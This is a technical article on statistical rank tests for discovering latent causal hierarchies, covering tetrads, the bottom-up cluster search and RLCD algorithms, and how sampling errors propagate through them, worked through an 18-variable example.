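# Finite-sample rank testing and error propagation in the discovery of latent hierarchies

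## Hidden variables, covariance rank and test errors

Latent-variable discovery means inferring unobserved causes from the correlations among measured variables. A psychologist may want to infer personality traits from answers to a questionnaire. A neuroscientist may want to infer the functional regions of a brain from signals at hundreds of thousands of points in a scan. These traits and regions are latent variables, which influence the measured variables but do not appear in the data. Latent variables can also have latent causes, forming a hierarchy with the measured variables at the bottom.

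Several algorithms try to recover such a hierarchy from the bottom up. They first group the measured variables that share a parent, then group the parents, and so on. Each grouping depends on a statistical test, and the theorems that prove these algorithms correct assume that every test result is correct. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists correct statistical decisions among the standing assumptions of constraint-based methods in general, which infer causal graphs from such tests. With a few hundred or a few thousand observations, some results will be wrong, and how much that matters depends on which ones.

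### One latent variable and four measurements

The basic test dates back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that pupils' marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics were strongly correlated. He attributed the correlations to a single latent variable, general intelligence. Ying, Zhang and colleagues write his idea as a linear model in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025). Each mark equals a constant, plus the latent variable multiplied by a coefficient called the mark's loading, plus the mark's own noise term. The noise terms are uncorrelated with the latent variable and with each other.

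Let the latent variable have variance 1, and let the loadings of the four subjects be a, b, c and d. The noise adds nothing to the covariance between two different subjects, so that covariance is just the product of their loadings. Classics and French have covariance ab, Classics and English ac, and so on. Now put two subjects in the rows of a table and the other two in the columns, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6:

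| | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Classics | ac = 0.63 | ad = 0.54 |
| French | bc = 0.56 | bd = 0.48 |

This table is a cross-covariance block, the matrix of covariances between one set of variables and another. Its determinant, called the tetrad, is ac·bd − ad·bc = 0. The two terms contain the same four loadings, so they cancel whatever the loadings are. There are three ways to split four subjects into two pairs, each giving a tetrad, and all three are zero.

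The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. Here the French row is the Classics row multiplied by 8/9, so the two-by-two block has rank 1, although it could have had rank 2. A block is rank deficient when its rank is below the smaller of its two dimensions, which suggests that a few latent variables account for all the dependence between the two sets of variables.

### The linear hierarchy and the rank theorem

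*Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, a 2022 conference paper whose algorithm recurs below, extends the model to many latent variables on several levels. In the *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (2022) model, every variable is a weighted sum of its latent parents plus independent noise:

X = Σ b·L + ε for a measured variable, and L = Σ c·M + ε for a latent one,

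where each sum runs over the parents of the variable on the left. The arrows from parents to children never form a loop, some path connects every pair of variables, and only the variables at the bottom appear in the data.

The whole approach relies on the theorem that, for this graph, **the rank of the cross-covariance block between two sets of measured variables equals the smallest number of latent variables that separate the two sets.** Latent variables separate two sets if, once the latent values are fixed, the measured variables in one set carry no information about those in the other. For Spearman's marks, one latent variable separates any two subjects from the remaining two, so the rank is 1. *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2008) proves a more general version that covers many other kinds of graph.

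The theorem is useful because both sides of the block consist of measured variables. A direct test of whether X1 and X2 are independent of X3 and X4 given L1 would need the values of L1, which is hidden. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the separation can be detected from the rank without those values. However, the rank gives only the number of separating variables, so a search has to compare many blocks to work out where they belong in the graph.

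It does so by looking for pure children. The pure children of a set of latent variables are the variables, measured or latent, whose only parents are the members of that set. The covariance block between two pure children of L1 and all the other measured variables has rank 1, because everything the two share with the rest passes through L1. If one of them also had L2 as a parent, the rank would generally be 2 and would no longer distinguish the pair from others.

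The graph generally determines the rank of a covariance block, but particular coefficients can lower it. Suppose one measured variable has loadings of 0.6 and 0.3 on two latent variables, and another has loadings of 0.4 and 0.2 on the same two. Both latent variables are needed to separate this pair from the rest of the graph, but the loadings are proportional, so the block has rank 1, as if there were a single parent. Rank faithfulness is the assumption that every rank deficiency in the population comes from the graph and not from a coincidence of coefficients. The usual defence is that exact coincidences have probability zero if the coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution. Spirtes (2013), in *Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models*, makes this argument but adds that it does not settle whether the algorithms are practical. In the example,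 changing the 0.2 to 0.21 makes the rank 2 again, but no sample of ordinary size would show it.

Spirtes proved that the bound on the rank holds even if the latent variables influence one another non-linearly or in feedback loops, as long as the relations between the separating variables and the measured ones are linear. The bound can fail when those relations are non-linear. Ying and colleagues give an example in which two of the four measured variables also depend on the square of the latent variable. One latent variable still accounts for every correlation, but a tetrad that should be zero is not.

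### A tree with 18 measured variables

Most of what follows uses one example. At the top, M1 causes M2. M1 has three other children, L1, L2 and L3, and M2 has three children, L4, L5 and L6. Each of the six L variables has three measured children, with X1 to X3 belonging to L1, X4 to X6 to L2, and so on up to X16 to X18 for L6. All variables have variance 1, and every link has a correlation of 0.7. So X1 = 0.7·L1 + ε and L1 = 0.7·M1 + ε, with a noise variance of 0.51 in each equation.

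The correlation between any two variables is the product of the coefficients along the path that joins them through a common source, a rule that Sullivant and colleagues trace to the geneticist Sewall Wright's method of path analysis. A tree has one such path for each pair. The path from X1 to X2 runs through L1 and has two links. The path from X1 to X4 runs through L1, M1 and L2 and has four links. The path from X1 to X10 crosses from M1 to M2 and has five links.

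| Pair of measured variables | Example | Links | Correlation | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same L parent | X1, X2 | 2 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 18 |
| Different L, same M | X1, X4 | 4 | 0.7⁴ = 0.240 | 54 |
| Different M | X1, X10 | 5 | 0.7⁵ = 0.168 | 81 |

A rank-based algorithm can use only the information in these 153 correlations. Reversing the arrow between M1 and M2 would leave them all unchanged, so no amount of data on these variables could determine its direction.

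For {X1, X2} against {X4, X5}, all four correlations are 0.240, so the determinant is zero and the rank is 1. This agrees with the rank theorem, since L1, M1 or L2 alone separates the pairs. For {X1, X4} against {X2, X5}, the diagonal correlations are 0.49 and the others are 0.240, so the determinant is 0.49² − 0.240² = 0.182 and the rank is 2. The search should therefore keep X1 and X4 apart.

Testing four variables together does not always show whether they share one latent parent. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) describes three cases. All three tetrads vanish when the four variables share one latent parent. They also vanish when three share a parent and the fourth has a different one, as with X1, X2, X3 and X4. Exactly one tetrad vanishes only when the variables split two and two, as with X1, X2, X4 and X5. An algorithm therefore has to include X5 or another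 variable from outside the cluster to detect that X4 has a different parent, which is one reason a search runs so many tests.

### The null hypothesis and the two errors

The correlations so far have been exact, but an analyst has only estimates of them. With 200 observations, an estimate of a correlation of 0.49 has a standard error of about 0.05, and an estimated tetrad is practically never zero even when the true tetrad is. The analyst therefore has to test whether the estimate is far enough from zero to suggest that the true tetrad is not zero.

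A test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data are strong evidence against it. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as far from it as the one obtained. The analyst chooses a significance level in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below that level. A test can err by rejecting a true null hypothesis or by failing to reject a false one. For an accurately calibrated test, the significance level is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. The power of a test is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis, which rises with the sample size and with the distance between the null hypothesis and the truth.

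Chen and Fang (2018), in *Improved Inference on the Rank of a Matrix*, recommend testing the null hypothesis that the block has rank at most r against the alternative that its rank is higher. An algorithm that searches for clusters therefore adds a latent parent when the test fails to reject rank deficiency, whereas in most of science a discovery, such as that a drug works, comes from rejecting the null hypothesis. With a tiny sample, hardly any test would reject, and the algorithm would find latent parents almost everywhere.

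The same reversal occurs in the PC algorithm, a standard method for learning graphs without latent variables. The algorithm starts with an edge between every two variables and deletes an edge when a test does not reject independence (Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2008, *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*). Low power therefore leaves the graph too sparse, whereas in a hierarchy search it puts variables under parents that do not exist.

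In the 18-variable example, the search tests the pair X1 and X4 against the other 16 measured variables, and the true rank is 2. If the test fails to reject a rank of at most 1, the algorithm places X1 and X4 under one latent parent, which is a false merge. The error can spread immediately because the algorithm in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* joins overlapping groups. If the search accepts {X1, X4} along with the correct groups {X1, X2, X3} and {X4, X5, X6}, it puts all six variables in one cluster and merges L1 and L2 into a single variable.

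The opposite error is to reject rank 1 for a pair such as X1 and X2, whose block against the other 16 variables has rank 1. The search then fails to detect from this test that they share a parent. One such rejection may do no harm, since {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} can still pass, and merging these overlapping pairs restores the cluster. If enough of the tests wrongly reject, the search misses the cluster and never finds L1.

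The risk of a false merge depends on the loadings and on the correlation between the latent parents. If all the loadings equal λ and the two latent parents have correlation φ, the determinant for {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} is λ⁴(1 − φ²). In the example, λ is 0.7 and φ is 0.49, which gives the 0.182 above. Raising φ to 0.95 reduces the determinant to 0.023, while keeping φ at 0.49 and lowering the loadings to 0.3 reduces it to 0.006. The graph is the same and rank faithfulness holds in all three cases, but the evidence against a merge is weaker by a factor of 8 in the second and 30 in the third. Spirtes warned that where correlations are close to 0 or 1, an algorithm could be wrong with high probability unless the sample were unrealistically large. He still thought the approach workable, and cited simulations and real applications of BuildPureClusters, an early tetrad-based algorithm.

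### What an asymptotic guarantee covers

The main theorem of *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* is that the algorithm can "asymptotically identify" the hierarchy, apart from features that covariances cannot determine, such as the direction of the arrow between M1 and M2. The phrase covers two claims, which Kalisch and Bühlmann separate for the PC algorithm. In the population version, the algorithm is given every relation it needs without error, and the theorem is that it then returns the right graph. In the sample version, the algorithm has to test for those relations, and the claim is that, for any one population that meets the assumptions, the probability of a correct graph approaches 1 as the sample grows.

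Such a limit does not specify a sufficient sample size. That size depends on the population, and no single size suffices for all populations that satisfy rank faithfulness, because some lie arbitrarily close to violating it. Spirtes calls this weaker guarantee pointwise consistency.

It also needs a significance level that falls toward zero as the sample grows, which ordinary practice does not supply. Suppose an algorithm finds the rank of a block by testing rank 1, then rank 2, and so on until a test fails to reject. *A One-Sample Test for Normality with Kernel Methods* (2015) shows that, for such a procedure, the probability of a wrong rank is at most the significance level plus the probabilities of wrongly stopping at each lower rank. As the sample grows, the probabilities of stopping too early go to zero, but the significance level stays the same. In the 18-variable example, 18 pairs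 have the same L parent, and each gives a true null hypothesis. At a level of 0.05, the expected number of false rejections among them is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, whether there are a thousand observations or a million.

The significance level therefore has to fall towards zero as the sample grows, but not too fast, because a stricter level also makes false null hypotheses harder to reject. *A One-Sample Test for Normality with Kernel Methods* requires log(1/α)/n to go to zero, where α is the level and n the sample size, so α can be 1/n but cannot shrink like e⁻ⁿ. Kalisch and Bühlmann prove only that a suitable sequence of levels exists for the PC algorithm. Their sequence for growing graphs depends on the smallest non-zero partial correlation in the population, which the analyst does not know.

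At any finite sample size, lowering the test's level reduces false rejections but increases failures to reject a false null hypothesis. Suppose the truth lies three standard errors from the null hypothesis and the test statistic is roughly normal. A two-sided test at a level of 0.05 then fails to reject about 15% of the time. Lowering the level to 0.001 cuts the false rejection rate by a factor of fifty but raises the failure rate to about 61%, and in a hierarchy search each of those failures could cause a false merge. Four times as many observations would double the distance to six standard errors and reduce the failure rate at the 0.001 level to about 0.3%.

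## How a bottom-up search builds the hierarchy

The harm a wrong test does depends on how the algorithm uses the result, so this section first describes the algorithm with every rank correct. The algorithm in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* has three phases. It groups variables under latent parents from the bottom up, then takes the groups apart and rebuilds them to correct the greedy search's mistakes, and finally decides which latent variables have direct links. Huang, Low and colleagues (2022) prove its theorems and work through two examples in their *Appendix for "Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints"*.

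### The search for clusters

Throughout the first phase, the algorithm keeps a list of the variables that do not yet have a parent, known as the active set. At the start, this contains all the measured variables. The search looks for covers, where a cover is a set of k latent variables that are together the parents of a cluster. A cover can have several members because, as Dong and colleagues point out, no data can distinguish latent variables that have exactly the same neighbours. The search starts with k = 1 and repeats these steps:

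1. Take each subset of k + 1 active variables and find the rank of its block against all the other active variables. Record the subset if the rank is k or less.
2. Merge any recorded subsets that overlap, which gives the clusters.
3. Create a cover for each cluster, with as many latent variables as the rank. Remove the members of the cluster from the active set and put the cover in their place.
4. Return to k = 1 and start again. If step 1 recorded nothing, raise k by 1 instead.

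When no value of k yields another cluster, the algorithm links whatever is left in the active set into a chain.

The subsets need k + 1 variables because a block with only k rows can have rank k without being deficient. The pseudocode also allows larger subsets, but a set counts only if none of its proper subsets is deficient. In the 18-variable example, the block with X1 to X9 as rows and the other nine variables as columns has rank 1, since M1 alone separates the two groups. Counting X1 to X9 as a set would put all nine under one parent, but the rule excludes it because it contains deficient pairs such as {X1, X2}.

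The search has to find small covers before large ones. The block between {X1, X2, X4} and the other 15 measured variables has rank 2, because L1 and L2 separate them. A search that began at k = 2 would put these three variables under a nonexistent cover of two latent variables. Dong and colleagues prove that, in a graph without shared effects, a deficiency of rank k identifies a real cover once the search has found all the smaller ones. Their theorem also requires that the candidate set take no more variables from a known cluster than that cluster has parents. {X1, X2, X4} fails this condition, because it takes two variables from a cluster with one parent. For the same reason, the search returns to k = 1 after every success, since a new cover may itself belong to a small cluster one level up.

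The guarantee requires a cover of k latent variables to have at least k + 1 pure children and k + 1 other neighbours. L1 just meets this requirement, with X1 and X2 as its pure children and X3 and M1 as its other neighbours. Huang and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and draw several graphs that the algorithm can recover even though some of their covers have only k other neighbours.

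### Surrogates for latent variables

In the first round on the 18-variable example, only the 18 pairs with the same L parent have rank 1, and the search merges them into the six correct clusters. The active set is now L1 to L6, and the next round has to test pairs such as {L1, L2} against {L3, L4, L5, L6}, although none of these variables is observed.

The algorithm uses measured descendants as surrogates. Theorem 2 of *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* gives the condition. Let A and B be two sets of variables, measured or latent, with no member in common. Let X_A be the measured variables that A separates from all other measured variables, and define X_B in the same way for B. Then

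rank(Σ_A,B) = rank(Σ_X_A,X_B),

where Σ is the cross-covariance block between the two sets in its subscript. The simplest case uses measured pure descendants, which are the measured variables that a chain of pure children connects to the set. For L1 these are X1, X2 and X3.

The test of {L1, L2} against {L3, L4, L5, L6} therefore uses the block of correlations between X1–X6 and X7–X18. Each of its six rows contains 0.240 three times, for the children of L3, and 0.168 nine times, for the children of L4 to L6. The rows are identical, so the rank is 1 and the search groups L1 with L2. For {L1, L4} against {L2, L3, L5, L6}, the rows for X1–X3 contain 0.240 six times and then 0.168 six times, while the rows for X10–X12 contain these values in the reverse order. The rank is 2, so the search does not group L1 with L4.

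A latent set also needs enough surrogates. If two latent variables had only one measured child between them, the block would have a single row, and its rank could not exceed 1. Dong and colleagues show that a set of pure children gives the right rank if the block between those children and their latent parents has rank equal to the number of parents. The requirement of k + 1 pure children is there partly to ensure this.

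The theorem refers to descendants in the true graph, but the algorithm can use only the graph it has learned so far. With correct tests and no false clusters, the two sets of descendants are the same. But if X4 had wrongly joined the cluster of L1, it would appear in every later block that represents L1.

### The 18-variable example to the end

The second round tests 15 pairs of latent variables and finds six with rank 1. These six pairs merge into two groups, {L1, L2, L3} and {L4, L5, L6}, whose new parents are M1 and M2.

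| Round | Active set before | Deficient pairs | Active set after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X1 to X18 | 18 of 153 | L1, L2, L3, L4, L5, L6 |
| 2 | L1 to L6 | 6 of 15 | M1, M2 |
| 3 | M1, M2 | None, since two variables are too few to test | M1, M2, with a link between them |

In the table's run, the search tests each latent variable as a unit. The pseudocode also lets the search replace some covers in the active set with their children before it draws subsets, a step Dong and colleagues call unfolding. If the search unfolds M1 in the third round, it has L1, L2, L3 and M2 to test. Any two of these have rank 1 against the other two, so M2 joins the children of M1, which gives the same link. Unfolding matters more when clusters overlap. In one graph from Huang and colleagues, a measured variable has parents in a cover that the search has already found, and a search without unfolding never attaches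 the variable to those parents.

All the covers in the 18-variable example contain a single latent variable, so the search never needs k above 1. Another example in the same appendix, with 16 measured variables, does. At k = 1 the search finds two latent variables above X1 to X5. Nothing else is deficient, so it moves to k = 2 and finds three covers of two latent variables each. The active set is then {L4, L5}, {L6}, {L7, L8} and {L9, L10}. Back at k = 1, the cover {L4, L5} is deficient by itself, because it contains two variables and L1 alone separates them from the others. The search adds L1, finds one more pair at k = 2, and links the two covers that remain.

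### Bond sets and the second phase

The greedy search can create a false cluster even when every rank is correct. In an example from *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, X9, X10 and X11 have different parents, L1, L2 and L3, with L2 between the other two. L1 is also linked to a cover {L4, L5} that has measured children, and L3 is linked to a similar cover {L6, L7}. Every path from the three variables to the children of {L4, L5} passes through L1, and every path to the children of {L6, L7} goes through L3. L1 and L3 separate the three variables from all the rest, so the block has rank 2. At k = 2, the search puts X9, X10 and X11 under a single cover of two latent variables.

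This mistake occurs because the search finds {L4, L5} only at k = 2, along with the false cluster. If {L4, L5} had already been in the active set, the search would have found at k = 1 that X9 and {L4, L5} share the parent L1.

Sets like {X9, X10, X11} are bond sets. A set of measured variables is a bond set if a smallest group of latent variables separating it from the other measured variables also separates some of those others from one another. Here L1 and L3 separate the children of {L4, L5} from those of {L6, L7}. Huang and colleagues prove that only bond sets can produce false clusters when all the ranks are correct.

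The second phase starts at the root of the learned graph and goes through the covers one by one. For each one, it removes the cover and its parents, then repeats the cluster search on the cover's children, siblings and grandparents. In the example, the repeated search places X11 with the group around {L6, L7}, adds a separate parent for X10, and then places X9 with {L4, L5}. It can do this because both two-variable covers are now available from the start. In the 18-variable example, the second phase removes the correct covers and rebuilds them.

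Theorem 4 states what this phase can repair. If the measured pure descendants of a learned cover form a bond set, then some of the cover's siblings, children and grandparents together form a cluster that is not a bond set. It follows that the first two phases find the right covers, but the theorem does not apply to clusters that come from a wrong rank. At several points, the proof reaches a contradiction by arguing that a smaller deficient set "should have been discovered earlier", which is only true if the earlier test was correct. The appendix says that the first phase ignores conflicts and leaves them for the second phase. No theorem supports this for conflicts caused by sampling error, so it is best read as a description of the code.

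### Links between latent variables

When the search creates a cover, it assumes the cover accounts for all the dependence among its children. This assumption fails if two of the children have a direct link or both cause a third. The third phase looks for such cases among each cover and its children. It starts with a link between every pair and removes a link when a cross-cover test finds a rank deficiency.

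In the 18-variable example, M1 might separate L1 from L2. To check this, the test puts one of M1's other children on each side, for instance L3 with L1 and M2 with L2. Since L3 and M2 depend on each other only through M1, any set that separates the two sides must contain M1 or otherwise separate L3 from M2. The block between {L1, L3} and {L2, M2} has rank 1 out of a possible 2, so M1 is enough to separate L1 from L2, and the algorithm removes the link between them. In general, the test tries separating sets of increasing size and divides the children of each candidate between the two sides. The guarantee for this phase also requires that a cover of k latent variables between two others have 2k more neighbours.

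The algorithm next looks for colliders, which are variables with two causes. Suppose L1 causes L2 and L3, and both of these cause L4. The block between {L2, X1} and {L3, X2}, where X1 and X2 are children of L1, has rank 1, so L2 and L3 have no direct link. Adding L4 to either side raises the rank to 2, because L4 depends on both L2 and L3. If both additions raise the rank, the algorithm marks L4 as a collider and points the arrows from L2 and L3 towards it. It then applies Meek's rules, a standard method for working out further arrow directions from the colliders.

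The 18-variable example has no colliders, so the output gives no direction for the seven links among its eight latent variables, and any of the eight could be the root. Theorem 10, the full guarantee, guarantees only the correct variables, links and colliders, and only after two simplifications of the true graph that leave every rank unchanged. The first merges certain redundant covers with their parents. For example, if M1 had no children except L1 and M2, the algorithm would return a single variable in place of M1 and M2. The second draws a link from every member of a cover to every pure child of the cover, so the output cannot show which of two latent parents influences which child.

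### What RLCD changes

In the graphs so far, measured variables appear only at the bottom. Dong and colleagues remove this restriction in an algorithm called Rank-based Latent Causal Discovery (RLCD). In their model, measured variables can cause both latent variables and one another.

RLCD begins by building a skeleton, a graph of undirected links among the measured variables, using the first stage of the PC algorithm with rank tests. To check whether a set C of measured variables separates X from Y, it tests whether the covariance block between {X} ∪ C and {Y} ∪ C has rank equal to the number of variables in C. If so, it deletes the link between X and Y.

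When a latent variable has several measured children, no measured variable can separate them, so they are all linked to one another. RLCD looks for cliques, which are sets of variables with a link between every pair. It takes the cliques of three or more variables that no other variable could join, and groups any two that share at least two members. In one example, the cliques are {X1, ..., X6}, {X2, X3, X7} and {X9, ..., X12}. The first two share X2 and X3, so they form one group, and the third forms another. X8 is a neighbour of both groups, so RLCD adds it to each and then searches the groups separately. In the 18-variable example, no measured variable separates any others, so the skeleton has all 153 possible links and there is only one group.

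The cluster search inside each group allows covers that contain measured variables. Suppose X2 and a latent variable L2 are the parents of X4, X5 and X6. RLCD puts X2 on both sides of the block and tests {X2, X4, X5} against X2 and the other variables. The rank is 2, one below the number of rows. X2 is one of the two parents, so RLCD adds L2 as the missing latent parent. At each value of k, RLCD first tries covers with only measured variables, then covers with one latent member, and so on, so it adds a latent variable only when measured variables cannot explain the rank deficiency.

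Colliders become a bigger problem in these graphs, because a shared effect can make a block deficient when the candidate children have no common cover. Before RLCD accepts a set, it leaves out each possible subset of the candidates in turn and retests the rest. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the candidates are X3, X4 and a collider, L2. The three have rank 2 against the remaining variables, which looks like a cluster with two latent parents. Without L2, X3 and X4 have rank 1, so RLCD rejects the set of three. This check finds colliders only among the candidates. A complete version would also search the other side of the block, but Dong and colleagues omit that search because of the computation it requires and restrict the graphs instead.

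RLCD has its own refinement phase, which deletes each cover along with its latent neighbours and searches again. This phase repairs large clusters that formed before the search found the smaller ones inside them, and its proof relies on the earlier result about bond sets. If there are no links between measured variables, RLCD returns the same graph as the earlier algorithm in the limit of infinite data.

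### Where a test result becomes an input

Both algorithms choose each test based on the results of earlier ones. The second phase runs new tests, but the first phase determines which variables they involve. The table lists each point where later steps depend on a result.

| Decision | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| A subset is deficient or not | Which subsets merge, and so the members of each cluster |
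| The rank of a cluster | The number of latent variables in its cover, which affects the size and expected rank of later blocks |
| The cover replaces its children in the active set | Which subsets the next round can test |
| The learned graph supplies the surrogates | The rows and columns of every later block with a latent variable in it |
| No subset is deficient at this k | The move to k + 1, which relies on having found all the smaller covers |
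| A learned cover has certain children, siblings and grandparents | The variables that the second phase searches again |
| A cross-cover test removes a link | Which triples the collider test examines, and with which blocks |
| A triple is a collider or not | The directions that Meek's rules give to other arrows |
| RLCD deletes a link from its first skeleton | Which separating sets it tries for other links, and which variables it searches together |
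| RLCD's collider check rejects a set | Whether that set can form a cluster |

Dong and colleagues' code partly allows for wrong test results. They write that rank tests can contradict one another with finite data, so the program checks that a new cluster would not create a loop of arrows before accepting it. They also use a significance level of 0.005 in the search for latent variables but a larger one for the first skeleton, which keeps more links. The later phases need those links because a link that the first phase deletes by mistake can leave the children of one latent variable in different groups.

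## Testing the rank of a block of covariances

A rank test compares a sample block's distance from a lower rank with the distance that noise alone would usually produce. The simplest case is two variables against two, because it involves only one determinant, the tetrad.

### The sample tetrad and its standard error

For {X1, X2} against {X4, X5}, the sample tetrad is s₁₄s₂₅ − s₁₅s₂₄, where each s is a sample covariance. If the data are normal, its variance depends only on the covariances of the four variables. The statistician John Wishart derived the formula in 1928. Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant (2008), in *Algebraic Factor Analysis*, apply it after multiplying the sample tetrad by (N − 1)/(N − 2), which removes a small bias. When the true tetrad is zero, the variance is

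(N + 1) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) · D₁₂ · D₄₅ − D₁₂₄₅ / (N − 2),

where N is the number of observations and each D is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the variables in its subscript. In the 18-variable example, D₁₂ and D₄₅ are both 0.760 and D₁₂₄₅ is 0.517. With 200 observations the variance is 0.00033, so the standard error is 0.018.

In practice the analyst puts sample covariances into this formula and divides the tetrad by the resulting standard error. The ratio is approximately standard normal if the null hypothesis is true. At a level of 0.05 the test rejects when the tetrad is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is about 0.036 for this block. The true tetrad for {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} is 0.182. If the sample covariances equaled the true ones, the standard error for that block would be 0.044, the ratio 4.2 and the p-value about 0.00003, and the search would correctly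 keep X1 and X4 apart.

The normal approximation requires at least one of the four covariances in the block to be non-zero. A small error in s₁₄ changes the tetrad by that error multiplied by s₂₅. If all four true covariances are zero, the tetrad contains only products of two errors. Its variance then shrinks like 1/N² instead of 1/N, and the ratio is not normal even in a very large sample. No covariance in the 18-variable example is zero, but variables far apart in a deep hierarchy can be very weakly correlated.

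*Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models* (2018) reports that the approximation is poor when correlations are weak, and that in larger models the variances are hard to estimate reliably even when correlations are stronger. It proposes a different estimate for variables with mean zero. The analyst multiplies X1·X4 in one observation by X2·X5 in the next, then subtracts the product of X1·X5 in the first observation and X2·X4 in the second. Because the two observations are independent, the expected difference is exactly the true tetrad. The analyst then averages the differences over all consecutive pairs of observations, which gives an estimate whose sampling variability is easier to estimate.

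### A distribution-free version

Wishart's formula uses only covariances because they determine the sampling error of a covariance when the data are normal. For other distributions, the error also depends on fourth moments, which are averages of products of four variables, such as X1·X2·X4·X5. In 1990 the sociologist Kenneth Bollen proposed a test that estimates the fourth moments from the data, and he later developed the approach with Kwok-fai Ting.

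The test uses the fourth moments to estimate how much each of the four sample covariances varies and how they vary together. It combines these estimates with the effect of each covariance on the tetrad to estimate the tetrad's variance. The squared tetrad divided by this variance has approximately a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (2013) gives the conditions, which are finite fourth moments and at least one non-zero covariance among the four. A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom is the square of a standard normal variable, so the threshold at a level of 0.05 is 1.96², or 3.84.

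Two earlier algorithms for finding clusters are based on tetrads: BuildPureClusters (Silva et al., 2006) and FindOneFactorClusters, or FOFC (Kummerfeld and Ramsey, 2016). *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, a forerunner of the 2006 paper, mentions both the normal-theory test and Bollen's fourth-moment version. FOFC begins with triples of variables whose tetrads vanish whatever the fourth variable is. For {X1, X2, X3} there are 15 possible fourth variables. Each gives three tetrads, but the third is the difference of the other two, which leaves 30 to test.

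With so many tests, some will probably reject by chance. Drton and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level by the number of tetrads, which here would give 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. This limits false rejections but reduces power. They add that a single statistic combining the tetrads can be more powerful.

Tetrads are enough for these two algorithms because, as *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* points out, both assume that every measured variable has only one latent parent. With covers of two or more latent variables, the search also has to distinguish between higher ranks, such as 2 and 3, which would require larger determinants.

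### Canonical correlations

The general test uses the canonical correlations between two sets of variables. The first is the highest correlation between any linear combination of one set and any linear combination of the other. Each later one is the highest correlation among combinations that are uncorrelated with all the earlier pairs, and there are as many canonical correlations as variables in the smaller set. In the population, the number of non-zero canonical correlations equals the rank of the block.

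Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, show how to compute them with a singular value decomposition. Let Σ_A and Σ_B be the covariance matrices within the two sets, and Σ_AB the block between them. The canonical correlations are the singular values of the whitened block,

Σ_A^(−1/2) · Σ_AB · Σ_B^(−1/2).

Whitening replaces the variables in each set with uncorrelated linear combinations, each with variance 1. The transformation is invertible, so it does not change the rank of the covariance block. Without it, recording X1 in different units would change the singular values even though the relationships were the same.

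For {X1, X4} against {X2, X5}, the best combinations are sums and differences, because the two halves of the block are symmetrical. The sums X1 + X4 and X2 + X5 each have variance 2 + 2(0.240) = 2.480. Their covariance is 2(0.49 + 0.240) = 1.460, so their correlation is 1.460/2.480 = 0.589. The differences X1 − X4 and X2 − X5 each have variance 1.520, and their covariance is 0.500, so their correlation is 0.329.

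The sums are correlated mainly because of what L1 and L2 have in common, and the differences are correlated because L1 and L2 are different variables. If all four measured variables had one parent and equal loadings, that parent would cancel out of both differences, so the second canonical correlation would be zero. The test for a single parent therefore checks whether 0.329 is too large to be noise.

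### The test statistic

To test for rank at most r, the analyst sets aside the r largest canonical correlations and tests whether the others are all zero. With p variables in one set and q in the other, the statistic is

**−(N − (p + q + 3)/2) · Σ log(1 − cᵢ²), summed from i = r + 1 to min(p, q),**

where cᵢ is the i-th largest sample canonical correlation and log is the natural logarithm. If the data are normal and the true rank is r, the statistic has approximately a chi-square distribution with (p − r)(q − r) degrees of freedom.

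The logarithms come from a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the best model of rank r fits the data with how well a model with no limit on the rank fits them. Multiplying the sum by −N would give twice the logarithm of that ratio. Each 1 − cᵢ² is the share of the variance in one combination that its partner does not explain. For a small correlation, −log(1 − c²) is close to c², so the statistic is roughly N times the sum of the squared correlations beyond the first r.

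The degrees of freedom equal the number of constraints that the null hypothesis imposes. An unrestricted p-by-q matrix has pq free entries. In a matrix of rank r, r of the rows can be chosen freely, which takes rq numbers, and each of the other p − r rows is a combination of those with r weights. That makes rq + r(p − r) = r(p + q − r) free numbers. Subtracting this from pq leaves (p − r)(q − r) constraints. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) doubles this count because its data are complex numbers.

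Rank 1 imposes one constraint on a two-by-two block, that the tetrad is zero. On the block between {X1, X2} and the other 16 measured variables, it imposes 1 × 15 = 15 constraints. That block contains 120 tetrads, but in the population 15 of them imply the rest.

For {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} with 200 observations, the multiplier is 200 − 7/2 = 196.5. If the sample canonical correlations equal the true ones, the statistic for rank at most 1 is −196.5 × log(1 − 0.329²) = 196.5 × 0.1145, or about 22.5. The threshold with one degree of freedom is 3.84, so the test rejects with a p-value of about two in a million. The squared ratio from the tetrad test on the same numbers is about 17.5. The two tests have the same null hypothesis but use different approximations, so they can disagree in borderline cases.

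The search itself would test {X1, X4} against all 16 other variables. The extra children of L1 and L2 strengthen the evidence against the merge. They raise the second canonical correlation from 0.329 to 0.403 and the statistic computed from the true correlations from 22.5 to 33.7. But the wider block also brings more noise. With 15 degrees of freedom, the threshold is 25.0, and noise adds roughly 15 to the statistic in a typical sample.

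### Bartlett's correction

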